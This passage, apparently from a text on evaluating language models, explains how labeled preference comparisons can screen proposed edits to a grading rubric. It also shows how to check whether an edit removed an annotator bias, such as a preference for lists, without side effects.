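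Comparisons also help screen edits. Jia and colleagues used labeled pairs to select changes to their general rubric. They report that an untrained language model mostly proposes poor edits, many of which make the rubric worse. Without labels, they would have had to judge each edit by how sensible it sounded.

Old comparisons go out of date as safety policies and users' needs change, and they contain biases that a developer may want to remove. If annotators liked lists, an edit that correctly removes this preference will lower agreement with their labels. The developer can allow for this by dividing the comparisons into pairs that differ in formatting and pairs that don't. If the edit worked as intended, agreement should fall in the first group and stay about the same in the second. A fall in the second group would mean that the new rule changed something besides the preference for lists.
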